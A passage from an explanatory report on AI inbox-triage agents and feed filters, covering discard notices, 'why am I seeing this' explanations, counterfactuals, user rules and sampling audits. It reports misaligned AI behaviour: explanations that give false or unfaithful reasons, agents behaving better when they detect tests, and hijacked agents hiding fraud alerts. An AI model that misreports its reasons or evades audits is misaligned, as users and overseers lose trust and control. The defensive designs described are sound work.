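Group chats are harder to classify. In a study for the Dutch competition and consumer authority, the Information Law and Policy Lab (2025) found the Act's line between private messages and public groups ambiguous for services that mix the two, such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Facebook. The classification would matter to a cooperative that posts its notice in a residents' group. A platform that isn't a small business must offer an internal complaints system, open for at least six months after the decision, with human review where software was involved. Other hosting services must provide only the statement.

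### The case against telling senders

Notifying senders also helps spammers. A spammer can send 50 wordings of the same fraud, see which ones the server refuses and use the rest. This advantage is smaller for a filter that many people share, because the spammer can already open an account with the same provider and look in its spam folder. It is larger for a personal agent, whose decisions outsiders can't otherwise observe. Someone trying to get a fake invoice past one particular accountant would learn a lot about the agent's filtering from a series of notices. A notice also confirms that an address is live. Silence doesn't fully prevent this, because just accepting a message can verify the address and attract more junk, as Klensin observes.

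Notifying senders can also harm the recipient. People have always been free to ignore a letter without telling the sender. With automatic notices, a manager would learn that an employee's agent ranks the manager's mail as unimportant, and a harasser would learn to switch to a new address. Silent discard protects someone hiding from a violent former partner, and requiring agents to notify every sender would remove that protection.

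The third problem with notices is their volume. If the agent in the running example notified the sender of every message it discarded, 99 out of 100 notices would go to people whose mail the user was glad to miss.

### Notice to some senders

The simplest compromise is to notify a sender only if the user has written to them before and their domain passes the authentication checks. Both conditions are necessary because authentication shows which domain sent a message but not whether the sender is honest, and a known address without authentication may be forged. This rule would stop nearly all misdirected bounces and keep strangers from using notices to probe the filter.

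Suppose 400 of the 4,500 discarded messages come from such senders, including 25 of the 45 wanted ones. The agent then sends 400 notices, and one in 16 is useful. If the senders of a third of those 25 messages try again by phone or in a new email, the user recovers about eight messages, and recall rises from 95.2% to 96.1%.

Notifying known senders would help people the agent already favours. The other 20 lost messages came from small local organisations, which may not qualify as known senders because residents rarely write to, for example, their housing cooperative. If none qualified, recall for their messages would stay at 78% while recall for everyone else's rose from 97% to 98%, slightly widening the agent's systematic bias. Users could correct for this by naming organisations that should always get a notice, such as a school, a landlord or a clinic, though they would have to think of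 them first.

Users can already make some of these choices with older tools. Sieve is a language for writing mail rules, and the IETF's *Sieve Email Filtering* defines two actions that refuse a message and notify the sender. The older action, "reject", can send a notice in the recipient's name. Its replacement, "ereject", refuses the message during transfer wherever possible, which avoids sending notices to forged addresses.

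An AI agent that discards a message after delivery would have to send its own message to notify the sender. The notice could use the same text for every discard, for example "This message was not passed on automatically; call if it is urgent", give no reason, and go out a few hours later. A uniform text reveals less about the user than an explanation would, and the delay slows down anyone testing the filter. The notice should also carry the empty return address that SMTP requires for bounces. Servers must not send failure notices to an empty address, and if agents followed the same rule, two of them could not keep answering each other.

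All these notices depend on the agent working as intended. An agent that an attacker has hijacked to hide a bank's fraud alerts would be unlikely to notify the bank. The mail server could send the notices instead, using its own record of what the agent moved, but automated alerts often come from addresses that nobody reads, so a notice might still not reach anyone at the bank.

Senders can help residents detect discarded messages by numbering them, which requires no change to the filter. If the cooperative heads its circulars "Notice 6 of 2026", "Notice 7 of 2026" and so on, a resident who receives the sixth and the eighth knows that the seventh is missing and can ask for it. The gap shows even if only one message is lost, whether a classifier made a mistake, the message was refused on arrival or someone deliberately suppressed it. Numbering works only for senders who write in series, and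 only if a later message gets through, so it would not reveal a filter that blocked everything from the cooperative.

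## Stated ranking criteria and "why am I seeing this" explanations

Discard logs and notices to senders cover the items a filter sets aside, but platforms more often explain what they show. Some publish a general list of ranking signals, which is the same for every user. Many also explain why a particular user is seeing a given post, ad or email.

### General criteria

EU law requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their rankings. Google's list of the signals behind Gmail's importance markers is a typical set of general criteria. It gives no weights, so a housing cooperative resident who reads that Gmail considers whom they email and how often still can't tell whether the cooperative's next notice will be marked important. TikTok's documentation gives users even less to act on. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice that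 the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

Stated criteria can be useful if the ranking is simple enough. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) reports that people can predict the behavior of even complex feed algorithms under certain conditions, one of which is that the algorithm is compact. A ranking that adds up hundreds of weak signals probably fails that condition, even if the operator describes it honestly.

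A list of criteria can also stay the same while the ranking changes. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated experiments that other researchers had run with automated accounts more than three years earlier (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The earlier experiments found that following an account influenced TikTok's feed most. In the new ones, watching a video had the strongest effect, and following did not seem to work at all on TikTok's website, even for ordinary accounts. A list naming watching, liking and following would have looked equally correct both times.

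### How platforms explain a single item

TikTok put its "Why this video?" explanation in the Share menu. According to Social Media Today, users who tapped it saw a couple of possible reasons, with a note that the reasons "may include" those listed. Meta's "Why am I seeing this ad?" has two parts. One lists the advertiser's choices, such as age range and location, which Meta can copy from the campaign's settings. The other, which Meta added in 2023, uses machine-learning models similar to those that deliver ads to list past activity that influenced the ad's delivery. The copied settings are accurate but cover only what the advertiser filled in, while the models' list can cover more and may be wrong.

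*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, by Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, divides Facebook's ad system into three processes. Facebook infers what each user is like, the advertiser chooses an audience, and an auction matches competing ads to available users. Facebook's explanations covered the inference and the audience but not the auction, so they left out how one ad wins over another.

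Many items come with no explanation. According to *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025), X explained its ads but not the posts or accounts it recommended. Instagram explained ads, posts and its Explore page, but not short videos or suggested accounts.

### How accurate the reasons were

To test an explanation, a researcher has to know the true reason, or at least enough to rule some reasons out. Andreou and colleagues (2018) therefore bought ads themselves. They first used a browser extension to collect 26,173 ads and their explanations from 35 volunteers, then aimed their own ads at the same volunteers and compared Facebook's explanations with the targeting they had chosen. Each explanation showed at most one attribute, however many they had used, and Facebook seemed to pick the most common. An advertiser who targeted a sensitive trait could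 therefore probably hide it by adding a very common one. Some explanations also suggested that the advertiser might have selected attributes that the researchers had never chosen.

Facebook's ad system has since changed a great deal, and its explanations have become vaguer. For *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 ads from 201 Facebook users in early 2024. They looked at ads for local businesses and services, where an accurate explanation should mention the user's area or something the user had done. For 67% of these ads, the explanation contained only generic facts, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. They suspect the cause is Meta's newer targeting, in which AI finds the audience and the advertiser specifies very little, but Meta does not disclose which ads use it.

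The clearest evidence of false reasons comes from TikTok. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts, collected the videos TikTok recommended along with its explanations, and checked each reason against the video's data and the account's history. Some accounts only watched videos, while others liked, shared or followed. Generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, appeared in every explanation. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything.

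This test catches only impossible reasons. If the account had left a few comments, the same reason would have passed, even if the comments had no influence on the feed. A user who comments occasionally would probably have believed it. The 34% figure is therefore the share of this account's videos with one provably false reason, and the share with a misleading explanation could be higher.

A stricter test would compare two accounts that differ only in whether they commented. Kaplan and colleagues have built most of what this test needs. They copy a TikTok account's viewing history onto new accounts, show that TikTok treats the copies alike, and then have each copy behave differently. They used the method to study feed controls, but an auditor could have one copy comment and check whether its feed changes as the explanation implies.

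Nobody can run that test on TikTok's "Why this video?" feature any more. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) report that the explanations Mousavi and colleagues studied had disappeared by the time they were writing. They also point out that official audits are circular when auditors use a platform's explanations as evidence of how its ranking works, because that evidence comes from the system under examination. Replacing it with independent tests is slow. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating the older TikTok experiments, and concluded that such findings often hold only for a short time.

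### Understanding, control and trust

An accurate explanation is useful if it helps people predict what the filter will do, notice its mistakes or change its behavior. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025) tested prediction and error detection directly, and asked participants which change would produce a different result. The 271 participants saw imaginary groups of five people who had each rated ten restaurants. A system picked one restaurant for each group by a fixed rule, such as the highest total rating. Some participants got no explanation, some got a sentence describing the rule, and some got the sentence and a bar chart.

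Each participant then answered six questions that involved predicting the choice for a new group, picking the change that would alter a recommendation, and judging whether a given recommendation was correct. Neither type of explanation improved participants' scores or their sense of understanding the system, though they understood some rules better than others. The experiment may understate the value of explanations, because everyone could see all the ratings and the rules were simple. A mailbox owner can't see the signals or the weights, so an accurate explanation would add more.

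Results on real platforms are also modest. According to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), early research found that explanations in Facebook's News Feed had limited benefits, partly because they were too generic or had little to do with the individual user.

Castleman and Korolova examined whether explanations lead users to controls that work. They asked a random half of participants to tell Facebook to "See less" of a topic, either parenting or weight control. Two weeks into the study, the share of parenting ads had fallen from 16.3% to 13.9% among those who used the control and risen from 13.0% to 19.1% among those who did not. Neither this difference nor the one for weight control was statistically significant. With at most 22 ads per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. But when ads on the unwanted topic kept coming, most explanations were generic, so they gave users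 nothing further to adjust.

Explanations affect how people feel about a system, sometimes for reasons other than accuracy. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) reviews several studies of this effect. In one, with 97 participants, explanations written by a language model led to more trust and satisfaction than fixed templates because they were richer and more fluent. In another, with 341 participants, people trusted a fitness planner's recommendations less when the explanation revealed that the planner had used their friends' social media activity.

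In *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), 129 people rated purely positive explanations of film recommendations as more trustworthy and transparent than those that also mentioned drawbacks, although the effect may partly reflect how well participants knew the films. *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) found that the explanation style users rated most effective did not perform best on objective measures.

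An operator that uses user ratings to improve its explanations could therefore end up with fluent, flattering ones. This is especially worrying with targeted suppression, where the operator or a hijacked agent has a motive to reassure the user. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that deceptive systems that explain themselves persuade people more than honest AI systems do.

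### Why nothing explains a missing item

"Why am I seeing this" buttons appear only beside items the user can see, so the resident has none for a water notice that AI Inbox left out. Reading the explanations for all 1,500 messages shown in the running example would not help much either, because together they don't provide a rule that accounts for the other 4,500.

Researchers have studied the reverse question, "why am I not seeing this?", usually for the engineers who run recommendation systems. In *Why-Not Questions & Explanations for Collaborative Filtering*, Stratigi, Tzompanaki and Stefanidis classify such questions by whether the item is absent or just ranked too low, whether the question concerns one item or a group, and whether it involves a comparison with something shown. They study systems that recommend what similar users liked. The possible causes they list are that the item isn't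 in the database, the list is too short, two items tied, or too few similar users rated the item.

They leave ordinary users for later work because someone who doesn't know what is available can hardly ask why it is missing. Questions about groups partly avoid this problem. Stratigi and colleagues give the example of a woman who wonders why a careers site never suggests managerial jobs to her. She can ask this without knowing of any particular vacancy. A resident could likewise ask why the agent never shows mail from local associations, which is a reasonable way to look for systematic bias.

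### A worked answer for the water notice

Suppose the resident hears about the water from a neighbour and asks the agent why the notice never appeared. The operator could use a discard log to see which filter removed the message. The operator also needs the resident's data from when the filter removed it, because the data may have changed since. It can then search for a counterfactual, a small change to the facts that would have led to a different decision.

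A simple agent might give each message points and show only those that score 40 or more. Every message starts with 10 points. The agent adds 30 if the user has ever written to the sender, 25 if the user opened the sender's last three messages, and 20 if the text mentions a date in the coming week. It subtracts 15 if the message came through a mailing service. The notice mentions Thursday and came through a mailing service, and the resident has neither written to the cooperative nor opened its recent circulars. Its score is 10 + 20 − 15 = 15.

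| Single change, all else equal | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | No |
| The cooperative sends it from an ordinary address | 30 | No |
| The resident had opened the last three circulars | 40 | Yes |
| The resident had once written to the cooperative | 45 | Yes |

A useful answer would be "Archived because you have never written to this sender and don't open its circulars. If you had done either, it would have been shown." The resident can see that this is a poor reason to hide a water warning, and knows what to change. The cooperative can also see from the second row that switching its mailing service would not have solved the problem.

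The answer changes if messages compete for space. Suppose a morning summary has room for ten messages and the tenth, a furniture sale, scored 48. Opening the circulars or writing to the cooperative would no longer have been enough alone, but doing both would have given the notice 70 points. The agent should name the furniture sale as the message that took the last place, because many users would understand that comparison faster than a score.

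Real systems seldom have just five simple rules. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find which items in a user's history put one recommendation above another. In their example, a user would have seen *Braveheart* ranked above *Alien* had they not liked *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*. Across three datasets and two recommendation systems, their main method found a set of items whose removal reversed the order for 77% to 92% of users. These sets averaged 7 to 24 items, which is a lot to read.

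Both films in each pair were already in the user's top ten. A discarded item may rank thousands of places lower and would probably need larger changes to the user's history. For some pairs no realistic change would work, because one item is so much more popular. The explanations also rely heavily on popular items. When Varasteh and colleagues excluded the most popular 15% of items from the explanations, the share of users on the music dataset who could be given one fell from over 80% to about 25%. They have not yet tested whether people find such explanations helpful.

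Counterfactuals can expose deliberate hiding as well as honest errors if the person asking can choose which change to test. *Why-Not Explainable Graph Recommender* searches for user actions that, if added or removed, would bring a missing item to the top of the list. For a deliberately hidden message, there may be no such action. Suppose a fraud alert from the user's bank scores 70, but an attacker's rule archives everything from that bank. The same text under another bank's name would have gone through, and an honest operator's server could run that comparison. An operator that had hidden the message would have no reason to include the comparison in its answer, so users or outside auditors would need to be able to submit edited copies of a message and see the result.

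### When a language model gives the reason

The points agent can report its reasons exactly, because it decides by adding up points. A triage agent built on a language model has no such sum to report. It chooses which messages to archive through a very large number of unlabelled calculations. If the user asks why it archived the water notice, the model writes new text that fits the message, the decision and the question, but nothing in that process ensures that the text describes the earlier calculations. The product may even send the question to a different model.

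It is better to ask the model to write out its reasoning before it decides, because the written steps can then influence the decision. They may still leave out something that affected the decision, such as the look of a mailing-service footer.

Recent work on recommendation systems suggests that faithful explanation is hard even with tools designed for it. Yu (2025), in *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, finds that leading counterfactual methods often produce factually inaccurate explanations. Varasteh and colleagues guard against this by removing the items an explanation names, rerunning the recommender, and counting the explanation only if the order reverses. Their method found no valid explanation for 8% to 23% of users. A language model asked for a reason nearly always supplies one, and usually nobody checks that reason with a rerun.

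The same check would work on an agent. Suppose the agent's stated reason is that the notice duplicated an earlier circular. The mail server could keep a copy of the mailbox as it was, delete the circular from the copy and have the agent sort the notice again. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each version needs several runs. If the agent archives the notice in 18 of 20 runs with the circular present and in 17 of 20 without it, the stated reason explains very little of the decision. If removing the mailing-service footer cuts that to 3 of 20, the footer probably explains most of the decision.

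That makes 60 runs per message, or 270,000 a month for all 4,500 discards, so an operator would have to limit the check to messages that users ask about or to a small sample. The results would also be less reliable if the agent could distinguish tests from real mail and behaved better during tests.

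## Filter rules set by the user and filters that learn

An explanation may help a resident understand why the water notice disappeared, but the resident needs some control over the filter to keep the next one visible. Users can write fixed rules, which software applies the same way every time. They can also influence a learned filter, which infers what matters from the messages they open, answer, skip or rate. Some AI inboxes now accept instructions in plain language. These look like fixed rules, but a language model interprets them anew for each message.

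The difference between rules set by the user and filters that learn matters when a user wants a guarantee. For example, a tenant may want to be sure the mailbox never hides mail from the landlord, who writes about twice a month from office@landlord.example.

### "Never hide mail from my landlord"

In *Prioritize My Inbox Advances the State of the Email Filtering Art* (Practical 365, 2025), the technology writer Tony Redmond traces rules for sorting email back to a patent on a Digital Equipment Corporation system that sorted new mail by rules the mailbox owner had written.

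A Gmail filter is a saved search. According to Google's *Create rules to filter your emails*, the user enters criteria such as a sender's address, checks which existing messages match, and picks an action. For the landlord's messages, the tenant would tick "Never send it to Spam", but Gmail could still file them under Updates, which AI Inbox doesn't scan. Bard College's *Filtering messages in Gmail* lists a separate "Categorize as" action, so the tenant should set the category too. Gmail filters a reply only if it meets the same criteria, so if the landlord copies in a plumber, a rule based on the landlord's address won't cover the plumber's answer.

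Sieve, the mail-rule language, is more exact. A short script might read:

```
if address :is "from" "office@landlord.example" {
    keep;
}
if header :contains "subject" "reminder" {
    discard;
}
```

A message from the landlord headed "Rent reminder" matches both rules. As Guenther and Showalter (2008) explain in *Sieve*, "discard" only cancels the automatic "keep" that applies when no rule does anything else. The landlord rule includes an explicit "keep", so the server keeps the message. If the tenant had put the second rule first and ended it with "stop", the server would have discarded the message without checking the landlord rule.

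The language has two safeguards against careless scripts. The server keeps any message that no rule matches, because people tend to overlook cases. If a script fails with an error, the server must notify the user and keep the message. The "address" test also ignores the display name, so a stranger can't match a rule just by calling himself "Landlord". Scripts run only at final delivery, so they can't recover a message that the server has already refused.

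With a learned filter, the tenant doesn't write rules. They can reply to the landlord's emails, move them out of spam, or add the landlord to their contacts. Google's *Fix issues with valid emails in Spam* says that mail from contacts "won't go to Spam". The University of Tennessee, Knoxville's IT help page, *Gmail*, says only that Gmail gives such mail a lower spam score. If the university's page is right, a message that looks suspicious enough for other reasons could still end up in spam.

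Microsoft's Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, accepts plain-language instructions. Microsoft's *Prioritize my inbox* includes the example "It's from my manager", and the tenant could type "It's from my landlord". Copilot then marks each new message as high, normal or low priority, and shows a few lines of reasoning when the user opens one it rates as important. Microsoft says the feature also draws on the user's past behavior and place in the organisation, so the instruction alone does not determine a message's priority. The table shows how each form would probably handle some ordinary changes.

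| What happens | Fixed rule | Learned filter | Plain-language instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord writes from the usual address | Matches | Usually ranks it well | Almost always recognises it |
| The landlord hands over to a letting agency | Misses it | Treats the agency as a stranger | Probably recognises it from the text |
| The tenant stops opening the landlord's mail | Still matches | May rank it lower | Probably still recognises it |
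| A stranger signs an email "your landlord" | Ignores the signature | Treats the sender as a stranger | May be fooled |
| The operator updates its model | No change | May change | May change |

A fixed rule fails in ways the tenant can predict and can fix by adding the agency's address. An instruction covers more situations, but nobody can list in advance the messages it will miss.

### How people write rules, and how models follow them

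Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared the three approaches. They asked 37 people with no programming background to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral and drawn many comments. Each participant first sorted 100 comments into "keep" and "remove", marking about 35 for removal on average. They then had 15 minutes with each of three tools to build a filter that would make the same choices. One tool learned from comments they labelled, one used keyword rules, and one passed written instructions to a language model.

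The instructions caught the largest share of unwanted comments, 23 percentage points more than the keyword rules and 21 points more than the labelled examples. The proportion of removed comments that participants wanted gone was about the same for instructions and rules. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three tools.

This result is less reassuring for somebody worried about discards, because the filter that works better overall can also hide more wanted comments. Suppose there are 35 unwanted comments, and 70% of the comments each filter removes are unwanted. A rule that catches 40% of the unwanted comments removes 14 of them, plus six that the user wanted to keep. An instruction that catches 63% removes 22, plus nine that the user wanted.

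Participants also found it hard to refine what they had written. Filters based on instructions reached 95% of their best combined score within five minutes on average and then levelled off, while rules kept catching more throughout the session. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing the ones they had, because narrowing took more thought. Over months, that habit would probably produce a filter that discards more and more, though a 15-minute session can't show this.

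Rules were easiest to write when participants had a specific topic or event in mind, and they worked badly for ideas. One participant tried to block personal attacks on organisations by combining a list of insults with a list of organisations, but the combination didn't capture who was attacking whom. Another liked instructions because the model could infer the other 990 words from ten examples. A rule suits a criterion as specific as a landlord's address, but "anything urgent about my home" needs an instruction.

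The study doesn't measure how often a model obeys a clear instruction about one sender. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models sometimes did worse than chance on nuanced preferences, but recognising a landlord should be much easier. Microsoft's help page gives no error rate for Copilot. Even if the model follows the instruction 99% of the time, and the landlord sends 24 emails a year, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. Testing helps only a little, because a model that passes all 20 test emails could still fail up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence, and the next version might behave differently.

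Microsoft has another design that avoids most of these problems. A user can ask Copilot to create an Outlook rule, such as one that moves emails from Alex to a folder. Copilot translates the request into a standard rule, shows the condition and the action, and waits for the user to confirm. The model interprets the request once, while the user is watching, and ordinary software then applies the rule. The user can see the rule in Outlook's settings and ask Copilot to change or delete it. If the landlord hands over to an agency, an assistant could propose adding the new address to the rule and let the tenant decide.

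### The "Not Interested" button

Feeds mostly rely on learned filters, which users correct with buttons. The main one on TikTok is "Not Interested", which users can find in the Share menu or by long-pressing the video. Kaplan and colleagues measured what this button does by copying accounts, a method that could also test explanations.

One study ran TikTok's mobile app on emulated Android phones, with five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, a new account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The feed adapted quickly. Cooking and betting each reached 44.5% of the videos shown to their accounts, and fitness reached 38%. For accounts that skipped everything, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the other two topics.

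The researchers then had copies of these accounts signal that they had lost interest. Some skipped every video within two seconds. Others watched each video on the topic and then pressed "Not Interested". In a preliminary test on cooking, with two accounts and a total of 400 videos for each behavior, the button had the largest effect.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
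|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from the figure for an account with no history. The full experiment was less clear-cut, as the button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs and the two did not differ significantly in the other five.

In the third phase, half the accounts stopped signalling and watched the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account saw significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept signalling. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. Unwanted topics could return within minutes, according to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* TikTok had not commented when the article was published.

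The button adds a strong negative signal to a running total, and later behavior can outweigh it. The accounts that relapsed had stopped pressing the button and gone back to watching the topic. A feed that responds to renewed watching is arguably working as it should. But a person trying to give up gambling might press the button because they expect to be tempted later, and a fixed block would be far more useful to them.

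The automated accounts followed a single topic and signalled more persistently than most people would, so the button may do less for ordinary users. The software that sorted the videos also missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so their true shares were probably somewhat higher. The researchers counted only videos on the chosen topic, so the study does not show what else the button removed. Someone who presses it on betting clips might also lose ordinary football coverage, with no sign of this in the app.

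### Which filter runs first

A rule that keeps all mail from listed senders can't protect messages that a learned filter has already discarded. In the mailbox with 6,000 messages, suppose the user lists 20 important senders, who account for 120 of the 945 wanted messages, and the learned filter would discard six of those 120. If the rule runs first, all 120 reach the inbox, and recall rises from 95.2% to 95.9%. If the learned filter runs first, the rule receives only 114 and keeps them all, so its record shows no errors even though six messages were lost.

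Copilot applies its priorities late in this sequence. It does not evaluate mail in quarantine, mail that a rule has delivered to another folder, meeting invitations, or messages with very little content. If a tenant tells Copilot to highlight the landlord's mail but also has a rule that moves it to a folder called "Flat", Copilot will not evaluate that mail. Copilot might also skip a one-line message from the landlord, such as "Water off 9 to 12 today", because it is too short.

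Microsoft publishes the order of precedence for Microsoft 365's email filters in unusual detail. According to *Order and precedence of email protection*, a user's Safe Senders list overrides a verdict of ordinary phishing but not one of malware or high-confidence phishing. A later version of the document shows that the list also overrides spam and bulk verdicts. If a user puts the same address on both the safe and blocked lists, the safe list takes precedence.

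Microsoft reports that users are 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder than in quarantine. This supports the exceptions that keep dangerous mail out of reach, but it doesn't measure how often Microsoft's high-confidence verdicts are wrong.

Employers can also overrule the user. An address on the organisation's block list stays blocked even if an employee has marked it as safe, so an employer could use the list to hide a trade union's emails. The employee's safe list may also fail if the organisation quarantines spam instead of sending it to the junk folder, as Microsoft's Strict preset does. Whoever runs the system decides how much a user's rules can do. Some browser makers, for example, limit the rules that ad blockers may apply.

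### An allow-list the model cannot override

The order of precedence can be written as a formula. For a message m, let S(m) mean that the message passes the security checks, A(m) that its sender is on the user's allow-list, and M(m) that the model would show it. An agent that receives the list as part of its instructions follows this rule:

shown(m) = S(m) and M(m, list)

Here the model still makes the final decision, and the list only influences it. A guarantee requires a different structure:

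shown(m) = S(m) and (A(m) or M(m))

If the landlord is on the list, A(m) is true, so the part in brackets is true whatever the model returns. The model can show the user additional messages but can't hide messages from a listed sender.

For this to hold in practice, the mail server has to evaluate A(m) with ordinary code. It should match the sender's exact address and require the message to pass the authentication checks, to rule out forgeries. An agent with permission to archive could still remove the message after delivery, so the server should reject the agent's requests to archive, delete, mute or mark as read any message from a listed sender. Only the user should be able to edit the list. Otherwise, text planted in an email could cause the agent to remove the landlord from it.

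Summaries need the same protection, so software other than the model should print each listed message's sender and subject above the model's text.

The security check, S(m), is then the only way to hide a message from a listed sender. A faulty filter could mistake the landlord's PDF for malware, and a dishonest operator could falsely flag it. Whenever the check blocks such a message, the server should therefore show the user a line with the sender and the time, but no link or attachment. The tenant can then phone the landlord without being exposed to a malicious link or file.

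With this design, if a criminal takes over the landlord's real account, their messages pass the authentication checks and go straight to the top of the inbox. Microsoft warns that overly permissive settings often let through spam and phishing that its filters would have caught, which is a good reason to list exact addresses instead of whole domains.

Attackers can write rules too. Guenther and Showalter describe students who leave themselves logged in at a public computer, where someone reduces their script to the single word "discard". The Sieve standard therefore allows servers to keep messages that a script has discarded and to reject scripts that discard all mail. Gmail lets users export their filters to a file, so they could compare it with an older copy to spot a rule they didn't write.

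### What a broken rule reveals

A single lost email is weak evidence of a fault in a learned filter, because such filters are expected to make mistakes. The same is true of a plain-language instruction, since the operator can always say that the model misread the message. A fixed rule has one correct outcome for each message, so if an email from a tenant's landlord passes every check and still doesn't appear, that email alone shows that something is broken or someone has interfered. A short program could search once a month for mail from every address on the user's list and check that the user saw all of it. This would detect even three suppressed messages among 6,000, provided that their senders were on the list and the server kept a record of what it received.

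Checking a filter against the user's rules doesn't show how it treats senders the rules don't mention. Of the 45 wanted messages lost each month, 20 came from small local organisations. If the user thinks to list two of these organisations and this saves four of the 20 messages, recall for local senders rises from 78% to 82%. That is still far below the 97% for everyone else, yet the monthly check finds no broken rules. An instruction such as "show me anything from local associations" could cover the others, but the user would have no exact standard for judging whether the model had followed it.

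A dishonest operator can also work around the list. It stores the user's rules, so it knows exactly which senders the user is checking and can suppress only mail from others.

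## Random sampling of discarded items

A user who checks discarded messages at random can find wrongly discarded ones that their own rules don't cover, because nobody knows in advance which messages the user will open.

Lawyers already check discards this way. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document, which can mean searching millions of emails. Software picks out the documents that look relevant, and people read only those. Before ending the review, the lawyers run an elusion test, reading a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed.

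Without a test, people are bad at estimating how much relevant material a search has missed. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. The search seemed to be going well because 79% of what they retrieved was relevant.

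Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that checking only the selected items cannot show how many wanted items were discarded. Suppose an agent shows the same 1,500 messages in two mailboxes and the user judges them identically, but the user wanted none of the 4,500 discards in one mailbox and all of them in the other. Someone who looks only at the shown messages cannot tell the two mailboxes apart, so any guarantee they give about missed messages has to allow for the second. A stronger guarantee requires sampling the discards.

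### From a sample to an estimate of recall

If a random sample of n discards contains k wanted messages, the estimated elusion rate is k/n. Multiplying by N, the number of discards, gives the estimated number of wanted messages the agent missed. If F is the number of wanted messages it showed, then

recall ≈ F / (F + N × k/n)

In the running example, a sample of 300 from the 4,500 discards would contain three wanted messages on average. That gives an elusion rate of 1%, or 45 missed messages. With 900 wanted messages shown, recall is 95.2%.

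Three is a small count, and another sample could easily contain one or six. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For three missed messages in a sample of 300, the interval is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 9 to 130 missed messages among all those discarded, so recall could be anywhere from 87% to 99%.

The same elusion result can correspond to very different levels of recall. ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*. Software discards 100,000 documents, and a sample of 383 of them contains five relevant ones, which implies 400 to 3,000 missed relevant documents. If reviewers have already found 30,000 relevant documents, recall is between 91% and 99%, but if they have found only 4,000, it is between 57% and 91%.

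Testers could instead estimate recall from a random sample of the whole collection, but this often requires reading too many documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) reports that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, testers would have to read about 38,500 documents.

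### What ten messages a day can reveal

A monthly sample of 300 discarded messages is about ten a day. At five seconds per subject line, reviewing them takes the user less than a minute a day, or 25 minutes a month. Reviewing every discarded message would take six and a quarter hours a month.

A clean sample doesn't mean that the agent made no mistakes. If 45 of the 4,500 messages were wanted, there would be a 4.4% chance that a sample of 300 contained none of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) explains a shortcut called the rule of three: if a sample of n items contains no relevant ones, then with 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 3/n. For 300 messages that is 1%, so a user who found nothing could still be losing about 45 wanted messages a month, or ten a week. The exact limit for 4,500 messages is 43.

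For the user who wanted 945 messages, a limit of 43 means recall of at least 95%. For the user in the earlier example who wanted only 90 and saw 45 of them, the same clean sample guarantees recall of only 51%.

Random samples are much worse at catching a few hidden messages. The table shows a case where someone has deliberately hidden three messages among the 4,500 discards.

| Discards checked per month | Time at five seconds each | Wanted messages expected in the sample | If it contains none, the most that could be in the pile | Chance of drawing at least one of the three hidden messages |
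|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 minutes | 1 | 131 | 6.5% |
| 300 | 25 minutes | 3 | 43 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 10 | 11 | 53% |
| 2,850 | about 4 hours | 28.5 | 2 | 95% |

Even in the 19% of months when the sample includes a hidden bank alert, the user would see it next to about three ordinary mistakes, with nothing to mark it as different.

The last row follows from a formula in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's paper. To have at most a probability δ of missing all of m hidden items, it is enough to check

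n ≥ N × (1 − δ^(1/m))

With N = 4,500, δ = 0.05 and m = 3, this comes to 2,842 messages. They also prove that any procedure that clears a bad pile at most 5% of the time, and fails a perfect one at most 5% of the time, must inspect at least 0.9 × N/m discards on average when the pile is perfect, which is 1,350 here. The proof covers procedures that have to work wherever the hidden items are, so a tester who guesses well where to look can find them sooner but loses the guarantee.

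### Accept on zero, and trying again

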